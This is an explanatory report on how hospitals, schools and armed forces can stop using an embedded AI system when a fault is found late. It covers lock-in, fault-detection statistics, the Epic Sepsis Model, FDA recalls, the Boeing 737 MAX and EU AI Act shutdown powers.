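# Shutting down AI in healthcare, education and the armed forces when a mistake is discovered late

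## What it means to shut down an AI system that public services depend on

Hospitals, schools and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in some of their daily work. Doctors use it to draft notes, teachers to prepare or mark exercises, and military analysts to sort drone footage. Over a few years, managers adapt staffing, procedures, records and other software to such a system. It becomes an *embedded system* once removing it would change the service itself. *Late discovery* means finding a serious fault in an embedded system after the service has wholly or partly given up its earlier way of working. Thousands of hospitals, schools or military units may be using the system by then, and someone, perhaps a health minister or a general, has to decide whether and how soon they can turn it off.

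### Four kinds of shutdown

People use "shut down" for at least four different acts. *Suspension* means stopping use for a time and deciding later whether to resume. A hospital might turn off its AI alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while engineers look into a run of missed cases. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the same system, as when an exam board goes back to last term's marking software because the new release gives odd grades. *Substitution* means having a different AI system take over the same work. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is an example to the extent that other models take over what Claude did. *Withdrawal* means taking the AI out of use altogether, as when a school district ends automated marking and its teachers mark essays by hand again.

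Success at one of these is poor evidence that a service could manage the others. A hospital that gets through a three-day suspension may have relied on overtime, postponed appointments and older nurses' memories of working without the AI, none of which could sustain it for a year. Rollback tests the service even less, since staff still depend on the AI throughout. It helps only if the older version lacks the fault and still works with current records, and a fault that stayed hidden for years may be in every version. Substitution shows that a service can change its supplier, but not whether anyone could do the work unaided, and a new system with the same underlying model may have the same fault.

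A ministry that withdraws an AI system over two years, rehiring staff as it goes, learns almost nothing about whether it could have stopped using it over a weekend. The claim "We can always turn it off" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies the kind of shutdown, how fast it would happen, and what service would be available afterwards.

### What any shutdown needs

Every shutdown requires four things. Somebody has to know about the fault well enough to identify which sites and past cases it affects. Somebody needs the authority to order a stop and make sure the order is followed. Somebody must be technically able to disable the system wherever it runs, which may depend on the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) as much as on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The service also needs a *fallback*, meaning the people, skills, records and tools with which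 it can run while the AI is off. The fallback can be another piece of software in a rollback or substitution, but in a withdrawal it is usually people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a similar list. Its subject is human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but its chapter on the "off switch" applies to ordinary services with little change. The chapter distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. It lists six factors that determine the capacity to intervene: whether people can locate the process, whether they can observe it, whether they have authority over it, whether they can isolate it, how far important functions depend on it, and whether an independent fallback exists. Sienicki and Sienicki treat these as inputs to a mathematical function that they deliberately leave unspecified, so their scheme gives no rule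 for how far strength in one factor makes up for weakness in another.

For a public service a stricter rule seems right, at least as a first approximation: the weakest requirement sets the limit. Let $t_K$, $t_A$, $t_M$ and $t_F$ be the time from today until the service has, respectively, sufficient knowledge, authority, technical means and a working fallback. The earliest shutdown that keeps the service acceptable then comes at

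$$T = \max(t_K, t_A, t_M, t_F).$$

Suppose a hospital group has confirmed a fault in the software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The board can order a stop within two days, and the provider needs a week to disconnect the software from the patient records, but retraining enough nurses to do the ranking themselves takes nine months. Shutting down the software without making emergency care worse therefore takes nine months, even if the provider could disconnect it faster. The board could still stop after a week and accept worse care until the nurses are retrained, and it should if the fault is bad enough. It has to choose between these two harms only because the hospitals don't already have enough nurses who can take over.

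The formula doesn't account for how the requirements affect each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an intervention need not wait for a full explanation of the fault. A hospital with a rehearsed fallback can stop the system on a suspicion, while a hospital without one will want near-proof, so a good fallback shortens $t_K$ as well as $t_F$. But the fallback has to be independent of the fault. For example, nurses who learned to rank patients by copying the software's rankings are a doubtful fallback for that software.

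None of the four kinds of shutdown undoes the effects of earlier mistakes. When the software is switched off, the patients it ranked too low have already waited, and finding them is a separate job.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The four requirements are seldom all present at once. In the first months of a deployment, stopping is easy because the old way of working is intact and the contract is small, but nobody yet has a reason to stop. Some years later, the reason may be clear, but the old way of working may be gone. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this pattern for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes a passage from the book in which he says that early on too little is known about a technology's harms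 to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

If the two halves of the problem were independent, a government could reduce it by studying the technology harder before committing to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement in a law review, explains that this often fails because many effects only become evident as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The same spread that reveals the harm also makes the technology hard to remove. This is only a tendency, since some faults show up in a first trial and some old systems remain easy to leave.

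Because Collingridge was pessimistic about predicting harms, he preferred decisions that are cheap to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its *control cost*. Where that cost is unknown in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if they turn out to be wrong. He also favoured keeping several technical options alive, and many small units over a few very large ones. These choices sacrifice efficiency, since large uniform systems are often cheaper to run while they work.

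A small calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake. Say that one national AI system saves a health service £10 million a year and would cost £200 million to reverse, while a patchwork of regional systems, with some hospitals still working by hand, saves £7 million a year and would cost £20 million to reverse. Let $p$ be the chance that a fault forces a reversal at the end of ten years. Leaving aside the harm from the fault itself, the expected gains in millions are

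$$100 - 200p \quad \text{and} \quad 70 - 20p,$$

so the patchwork is the better choice whenever $p$ is above one in six. Collingridge would presumably have objected that nobody knows $p$, which was his whole point about early decisions. The sum is still of some use to a minister, who can ask whether anyone is confident that the risk lies below one in six.

Collingridge's warning signs transfer less well to AI. They were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and Genus and Stirling recount that he drew them from cases such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle. A hospital that subscribes to an AI service sees hardly any of these signs, because it can start within weeks for a monthly fee. At purchase, the decision looks very cheap to correct. The control cost builds up afterwards, as experienced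 staff leave without successors and nobody updates the old forms, and it does not appear on any invoice. A deployer who applies Collingridge's test only at procurement will therefore get a reassuring answer that goes out of date. Collingridge himself wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched.

Genus and Stirling also note that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in correcting it, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence over more powerful interests. This omission matters in public services because the patients and pupils harmed by a fault rarely sign the contracts for these systems.

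### Lock-in

A closely related idea in economics is *lock-in*, a state in which leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even though a better choice was once available. The economist Brian Arthur traced lock-in to increasing returns, which make a technology more attractive as more people adopt it. He described four sources of increasing returns, and each has a counterpart in public services. Set-up costs are spread over more users, so the existing system looks cheap next to any new one. Staff get quicker with the tool they have. People expect the system to stay, so they plan training and budgets around it. Each additional hospital or unit that exchanges data through the system makes it harder for any one of them to leave.

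Public services can come to depend on an AI system even if it isn't good. In *Understanding Carbon lock in*, Unruh studied energy systems and argued that technologies develop together with the public and private institutions around them, and that the combination can shut out alternatives, even better ones, for long periods. Replacing the system then leaves in place the budget lines, job descriptions and rules that developed with it.

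A current example is Maven, a command-and-control platform from Palantir that the American armed forces use to analyse battlefield data and identify targets. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders in a letter that Maven would become a "program of record", a status that brings stable, long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, reports that the step "locks in" long-term use. The new status probably made Maven harder to stop using, even though the software itself hadn't changed.

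Money already spent on an AI system is no reason to keep it, because that money is gone whether or not the service shuts the system down. The future cost of shutting it down is a valid reason to keep it, but must be weighed against the harm the fault will do if the system stays on. A service can therefore be right to shut down a system even when doing so is very expensive.

### How much AI the three sectors use

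In healthcare, over 80 percent of American physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said that they use AI professionally, about double the share in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) gives 72 percent and a sample of 2,051 for the same annual survey. The association's own figure is safer to use, but the exact percentage is uncertain. Physicians use AI mostly for paperwork and reading, including research summaries, discharge instructions, visit notes and billing codes. A physician who loses a summarising tool can, in principle, go back to reading the articles. That may be changing, since Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports from a newer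 survey that many physicians now also use AI in making clinical decisions. In the association's survey, 88 percent of respondents were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, which physicians would have to rely on in a shutdown.

Schools and pupils use AI for tutoring, lesson planning and marking. The difficulty of stopping depends on the share of schools that have handed marking, placement or course content to a system they could not quickly replace. General surveys of chatbot use do not measure this share, and a count of users would be a poor guide to it, since a pupil who uses a chatbot at home does not make the school dependent on it. South Korea's AI textbooks are much closer to this kind of dependence. The government brought them into classrooms in 2025, and they lost their official textbook status within months.

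*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial AI models, and about half a million use it nearly every day. Personnel use it for back-office functions and other tasks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher number from the same month, perhaps because officials count users in more than one way.

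Maven has far fewer users, a little over 100,000 according to Harper, and would almost certainly be harder to remove. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Since 1 October 2026, a new Maven licence has covered every command in the Corps, while the previous one covered only some. A unit that lost Maven would need the old reporting procedure, Marines who had practised it, and a headquarters that could still receive reports that way.

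## Why mistakes are found late

People go back to an old procedure only after someone finds that the new one is faulty. Serious faults tend to be found quickly. If marking software failed every essay, teachers would complain within days. The faults that last for years slightly increase the number of mistakes that a service already made occasionally. Staff saw some of these mistakes before the AI was introduced and still see some afterwards, so they can detect the increase only by counting. Often nobody can count the mistakes, or the count is wrong.

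### How many cases it takes to see a small fault

Take an invented diagnostic aid for radiologists. Without it, they miss 10 percent of the cancers in the scans they read. With it, they miss 12 percent, perhaps because the aid overlooks one type of tumour and they look less hard where it marks nothing. To find out whether the aid has changed the miss rate, a hospital compares two groups of patients with confirmed cancer, one whose scans the radiologists read with the aid and one whose scans they read without it. The number of confirmed cases it needs in each group is

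$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. Setting $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and setting $z_{\beta}$ to 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (statisticians call this chance the *power*). With the invented figures,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1056)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

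A hospital with 200 confirmed cases a year needs about 19 years to collect that many, while 100 such hospitals pooling their records need about ten weeks. After one year, a single hospital comparing its 200 cases with 200 earlier ones has roughly a one in ten chance of detecting the fault. It has missed about 24 cancers instead of 20, and the yearly number varies by about four through chance alone. Across the 100 hospitals, the same fault causes 400 more missed cancers a year. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, also spread its errors over people who each saw only their own debt notice.

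A larger fault takes far fewer cases to detect, because the formula for the number of cases divides by the square of the difference in miss rates. If the aid had doubled the miss rate to 20 percent, about 200 cases in each group would be enough, and one hospital could detect the fault within a year.

All of this assumes that there is a comparison group of equal size, with 3,800 confirmed cases that radiologists read without the aid, in similar patients and with similar scanners. Old records can serve for a while, but they match less well as patients and equipment change. Even a hospital that knew its old miss rate was exactly 10 percent would need about 1,900 new cases, which would take about nine years to collect. Once every hospital uses the aid, there are no new unaided cases unless the service keeps a holdout, a group that it serves without the AI.

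The ten weeks also depend on hospitals learning of a missed cancer at once, but they may not learn of it until the patient returns with symptoms, which can be years later. If a school's placement software puts a capable pupil in too low a mathematics class, the effect may take several years to appear in exam results, where it is mixed up with the effects of teachers, family and everything else. After an air strike, armed forces may never get to inspect the target and so may never confirm whether the software identified it correctly, and pooling doesn't help when there are hardly any confirmed cases.

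### How using the AI distorts the count

Once staff act on a prediction, the outcome no longer shows whether the prediction was right. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines this problem for models that warn of a preventable harm. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 200 of those 300 from deteriorating. The records show that only 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients deteriorated, so 10 percent of the warnings look right when the true figure is 30 percent. More effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

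If the model affects patients only through its alerts, the true share of correct warnings is

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)},$$

where $P(D \mid A)$ is the observed rate of deterioration among flagged patients, $P(A)$ is the share of patients flagged, and $CE$ is the change that the model has made to the rate of deterioration across the whole hospital. Here that gives $0.10 - (-0.02)/0.10 = 0.30$. In the simulations that Ansari and colleagues ran, the method recovered the true figures. But the hospital has to estimate $CE$ from the effect of the treatment, and that estimate rests on the assumption that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which nobody can test.

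A more direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for some patients chosen at random. Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection that those patients may get worse treatment once the model is part of standard care. A hospital can most easily justify the experiment in the first months, before its staff depend on the model.

The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A common research definition of sepsis relies partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. A hospital that judges tools only by their measured accuracy could therefore discard a good one or keep a bad one.

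Mistakes can also go unnoticed because staff defer to the AI. A nurse or teacher is often the first person in a position to notice a fault, but people tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit known as automation bias. Staff then agree with the software more often, and a manager may take that as a sign that it is accurate. Too many false alarms can also hide faults, because staff who have learned to ignore alerts won't check which ones were wrong. It is uncertain how often either habit delays discovery, and this would be hard to measure because researchers would first have to know about the faults that staff overlooked.

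Software updates shorten the time available for counting confirmed cases. According to a study cited in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received software-version updates. Suppose the provider of the cancer aid changes it every six months without telling anyone. The hospital then collects 100 confirmed cases per version, and a 19-year study would average results from 38 different versions. A study that pools cases across hospitals could still finish between two updates if all the hospitals run the same version.

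### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of late discovery in a hospital concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for sepsis. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic patient records, released the first version in 2018. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 past hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, about 7 percent.

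The Michigan researchers measured how well the model told patients apart using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* adds that only 12 percent of alerts were right. The model picked out 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, and this number matters most for judging what it added to ordinary care.

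Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh criticised Epic for using a definition that mattered less to patients, not for making an error in its analysis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Michigan researchers later suspected that some of the model's inputs also reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, because patients do not get blood cultures and antibiotics until they show symptoms.

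According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better and reduce false alarms. That is true, but the model was already missing two thirds of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold cannot catch more of them.

Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied two county emergency departments that still used it in 2023. They measured a sensitivity of 14.7 percent and a median lead time of zero minutes, which means the system typically gave no advance warning (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

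Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. It is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case due in the next 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 to 37 between hospitals, so one that works in one hospital may fail in another.

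Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, so no clinician saw or reacted to the scores. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under one definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered the first lactate test, a common sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. A smaller study of 31,951 hospitalisations, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found an AUC of 0.86, with 14.5 percent of alerts correct. These figures all measure prediction, and Wong and his co-authors say their study was not designed to find out whether the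 model saves lives.

The first version had presumably been weak since its release, but the Michigan test did not appear until about three years later. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, according to Epic's own count, which Wong and colleagues cite. These researchers wanted to test both versions silently side by side but could not, because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

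The researchers learned Epic's internal accuracy figures for the second version from company staff in a video meeting. Outside researchers often depend on the provider in this way. A provider that serves 100 hospitals may be able to carry out the ten-week analysis alone, which no single hospital can do, but it also stands to lose customers if the result is bad. It might well run the analysis anyway, and Epic did replace its model, but a deployer without access to the data has to trust the provider's account of what it found.

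### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. A recall does not always take a product off the market, because the maker may be able to correct it where it is.

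Of the 182 recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that went through the same main FDA route. That route does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Makers who skip validation may also be less careful in other ways, so the link does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls.

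Newer figures are somewhat lower and make the link look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among the 903 that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. The median time to recall was 458 days, and a quarter of the recalled devices took about three years or longer. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other features, devices with missing information about such studies had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, included no effect.

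The early recalls do not show that people generally find faults early, because recall data contain only the faults that somebody found, and many of the devices are too new for a slow fault to have appeared. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that the makers did not label as recalls, so a fault repaired that way would not appear in their figures. Finding a fault also did not always settle it, since 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

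### What incident reports and monitoring can catch

Incident reports work best when harm is sudden and visible. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In roughly three years on sale without AI, the system drew seven reports of malfunction and one of an injury. After the maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reportedly injured. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the AI was responsible, since the FDA does not intend such reports to determine causes and the number of operations may also have grown. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection.

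Manufacturers often investigate their own products. In an example that does not involve AI, KFF Health News counted more than 4,500 reports in which a heart pump, the HeartMate 3, may have caused or contributed to a death. In nearly 90 percent of them, the manufacturer said it had found no problem with the device or its use. People with heart pumps are very ill, so the manufacturer may have been right in most cases, but outsiders have little way to check.

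Incident reports are close to useless for a fault like the one in the invented cancer aid. When a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, there is nothing to report because nobody yet knows about the tumour. The reports have large gaps even for faults serious enough for a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching entry in either the FDA's incident database or the safety notices of 18 European countries, although imperfect matching of names may explain part of this. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* (2026), a review of the wider literature on medical devices, lists underreporting and the lack of a denominator among the main weaknesses of incident reports. Without knowing how many people used a device, nobody can turn the number of reports into a rate.

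Monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs and accuracy at intervals, whether or not anyone has complained. *SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan that calls for quarterly reviews and requires staff to revalidate the model if its AUC falls below 0.72 or if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10 percent. Some checks don't need outcomes, so a hospital can see within days that the AI has begun to flag twice as many patients, or that a laboratory has changed its units and the model's inputs are now wrong.

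Such checks detect change but are poor at finding a fault that was there from the start. A hospital that had used its first year with the Epic model as the baseline would have seen steady results. To find that kind of fault, a hospital has to pay for someone to compare the output with an independent standard, as the Michigan researchers did. Few hospitals do this routinely. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use never get a systematic re-evaluation, and *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after deployment. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* and found that three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

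Shared registries, in which many hospitals record cases in the same way, come closest to the pooled study in the calculation above, but they are expensive to run and their coverage is patchy. Schools and armed forces would find them harder to build. The Michigan researchers had their own hospital's records and an illness they could confirm afterwards. A school seldom has an agreed way to confirm that software placed a pupil wrongly, and an army that does confirm a mistaken target has strong reasons to keep the record secret.

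## Deciding whether to stop, and who may order it

An institution that confirms a fault in an AI system still has to decide whether to switch it off. A hospital that learns its sepsis alarm misses cases, for example, has to ask whether its patients would do better with no alarm, given its current staff. The longer the hospital has relied on the alarm, the less likely patients are to do better without it.

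### A rule for stopping

Let $c$ be the harm per month if the service keeps using the faulty system, and $w$ the harm per month if it works without the AI. Let $T$ be the number of months until a repair or replacement is ready, and $S$ the one-off harm of the switch, for example from cancelled appointments. Stopping does less harm overall when

$$(c - w)T > S.$$

In an invented example, 12 patients a month suffer a serious injury while a hospital uses the faulty software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A repair will take six months, and switching back to ranking by nurses would itself cause five injuries. When nurses ranked patients before the hospital bought the software, there were 10 injuries a month. If someone finds the fault in the first months, the nurses can still do this as well as before, so $w$ is 10. The hospital should then stop using the software, because stopping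 avoids 12 injuries over the six months and the switch causes only five. If someone finds the same fault years later, the nurses are out of practice and $w$ is 13. Stopping would now add six injuries, plus the five from the switch, so the hospital should keep the software until the repair arrives, even though it is worse than the nurses were when it replaced them.

With these figures, stopping is the better choice only while $w$ is below $12 - 5/6$, or about 11.2. If $w$ grows by half an injury a year as nurses leave or lose practice, it will pass that level after about 28 months. The Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model took longer than that to appear, about three years.

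The repair time matters as well. In the early case, stopping pays only if the repair is more than two and a half months away. In the late case, a longer wait seems to make stopping even worse, but only if $w$ stays at 13. It probably won't, because nurses who rank patients every day get better at it. If $w$ changes over time, the condition becomes

$$\int_0^T \bigl(c - w(t)\bigr)\,dt > S.$$

Suppose $w$ falls steadily from 13 to 10 during the first year without the software. The left-hand side is then $-1.5$ for a stop of six months, 6 for a year and 30 for two years. A hospital that expects a repair in six months should wait, while one that expects no repair for two years should stop, even this late. A provider that keeps promising a repair "in six months" can keep a faulty system running for years, because waiting looks right at every board meeting. After two years, the hospital has had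 25 more injuries than if it had stopped at the beginning.

### What the rule leaves out

Someone has to estimate $c$ and $w$, but $c$ is hard to measure when the fault is small. Measuring $w$ can be even harder, because after a few years nobody does the work without the AI. A figure like 13 would therefore be partly a guess, and managers who want to keep the system have a reason to guess high.

Using averages can also lead to a bad decision when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that $c$ is 8 and a one-third chance that it is 20. The average is 12, so with $w$ fixed at 13 the hospital keeps the software. But if a month's investigation could show which figure is right, the hospital could stop for the remaining five months if $c$ turned out to be 20, avoiding 30 injuries after counting the harm from switching. The investigation would therefore prevent about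 10 injuries on average. If the worst case were hundreds of deaths, it would make more sense to stop first and investigate afterwards.

The rule adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Say that four of the 12 monthly injuries happen to patients who speak little of the local language, and that they make up a tenth of all patients. Without the software, they would suffer about 1.3 of the 13 monthly injuries if the harm were spread evenly. The nurses could take over the ranking for this group alone, which would avoid about 16 injuries over six months and leave everyone else's care unchanged. The hospital can find this option only if it has counted injuries by group, and can use it only if the software allows staff to exclude some patients.

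Some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. If placement software puts pupils in lower classes because of their ethnic background, better results for other pupils do not excuse it. The school has to stop treating those pupils that way, and weighing harms and benefits can at most help it choose how. People who rely on a service also have rights. An emergency patient, for example, has a claim to be treated, and switching everything off overnight could violate it. Such claims are a good reason to plan the stop carefully, but they do not justify continued discrimination.

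### The Boeing 737 MAX

In a real case from aviation, a regulator had an estimate of $c$ and had to decide. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had an automated control system called MCAS, which was not AI but could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a directive on 7 November and, as FlightGlobal reports, completed a risk analysis on 3 December.

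The FAA's analysis projected up to 15 more fatal accidents over the MAX's service life if nobody corrected the problem, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Gizmodo reports this as one crash every two to three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

On a rough calculation, the rule supports grounding the aircraft in December 2018. Boeing was still reworking the control system nine months after the grounding, so $T$ was at least nine months. At one crash every two to three years, that is 0.25 to 0.38 expected crashes, or about 43 to 65 deaths at the average death toll of these two crashes. The lifetime average may overstate the risk in those early months, when fewer of the aircraft were flying. But $w$ was close to zero, because airlines had other aircraft and passengers could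 postpone trips, and most of $S$ was money. AirInsight, an aviation website, called the projected risk "clearly unacceptable".

The FAA argued that it had already lowered $c$. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes the agency as saying it used the analysis to validate its decision to warn pilots. According to AIN, the agency had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds. The decision to keep flying therefore depended on an estimate of how well crews would step in when the automation failed. Yet the directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). Hospitals and schools will also be tempted to leave the AI on and tell staff to be careful. This can be the right choice, but only if someone has checked that staff can act on the warning.

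At the projected rate of one crash every two to three years, there was about a one in ten chance of a crash in the 97 days after the analysis, so the second crash does not prove that the projection was too low. But the estimate rested on limited expertise. A review by the National Academies found that the FAA had no formal training for its risk method and "only one recognized subject-matter expert" in it, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* quotes a critic who says the FAA refused to discuss its data inputs with the reviewers.

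The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following another risk assessment. According to AirInsight, it was among the last regulators to do so. Other countries had authority over their own airspace and didn't have to wait for the agency that knew the aircraft best. The MAX was also unusually easy to ground, because airlines could replace it with other aircraft whose pilots had not lost any skills. A health service that depends on a faulty AI system will often have no comparable substitute.

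### Who can stop an AI system in the European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) gives several parties the power to stop an AI system. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software that marks exams, places pupils or ranks emergency patients, as well as the AI in many medical devices. The Act does not cover purely military systems.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it while it runs can disregard or override its output, decide not to use it in a particular situation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. An interrupted system must halt in a "safe state". This describes the state of the system, not the service around it, so triage software could halt safely, with no data lost, while 40 patients in the waiting room are still unranked.

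Article 26 requires a hospital, as the deployer, to suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The article has no exception for a service that would do more harm without the AI, so in the late case above it seems to require the wrong decision. The hospital might argue that the Act takes its definition of risk from a 2019 EU regulation on market surveillance, which covers only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose. By that definition, 12 injuries might be acceptable when the alternative is 13. Courts have not yet had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

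Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. If a hospital kept them for only six months and then discovered a three-year-old fault, it would have lost most of the rankings it needed to trace affected patients.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. The article sets no notice period, so a provider could comply by disabling the software for all its customers at once, even if some were not ready.

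Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal more narrowly than in ordinary speech, as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service or disabling it where people use it counts as a *recall*. So if a minister announces that an AI system has been "withdrawn" under the Act, hospitals that already have it may still be able to use it.

National market surveillance authorities can act against both providers and deployers. Under Article 79, if an authority has sufficient reason to suspect that a system poses a risk, it evaluates the system. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can restrict the system or have it recalled in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months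 to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority can order the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified.

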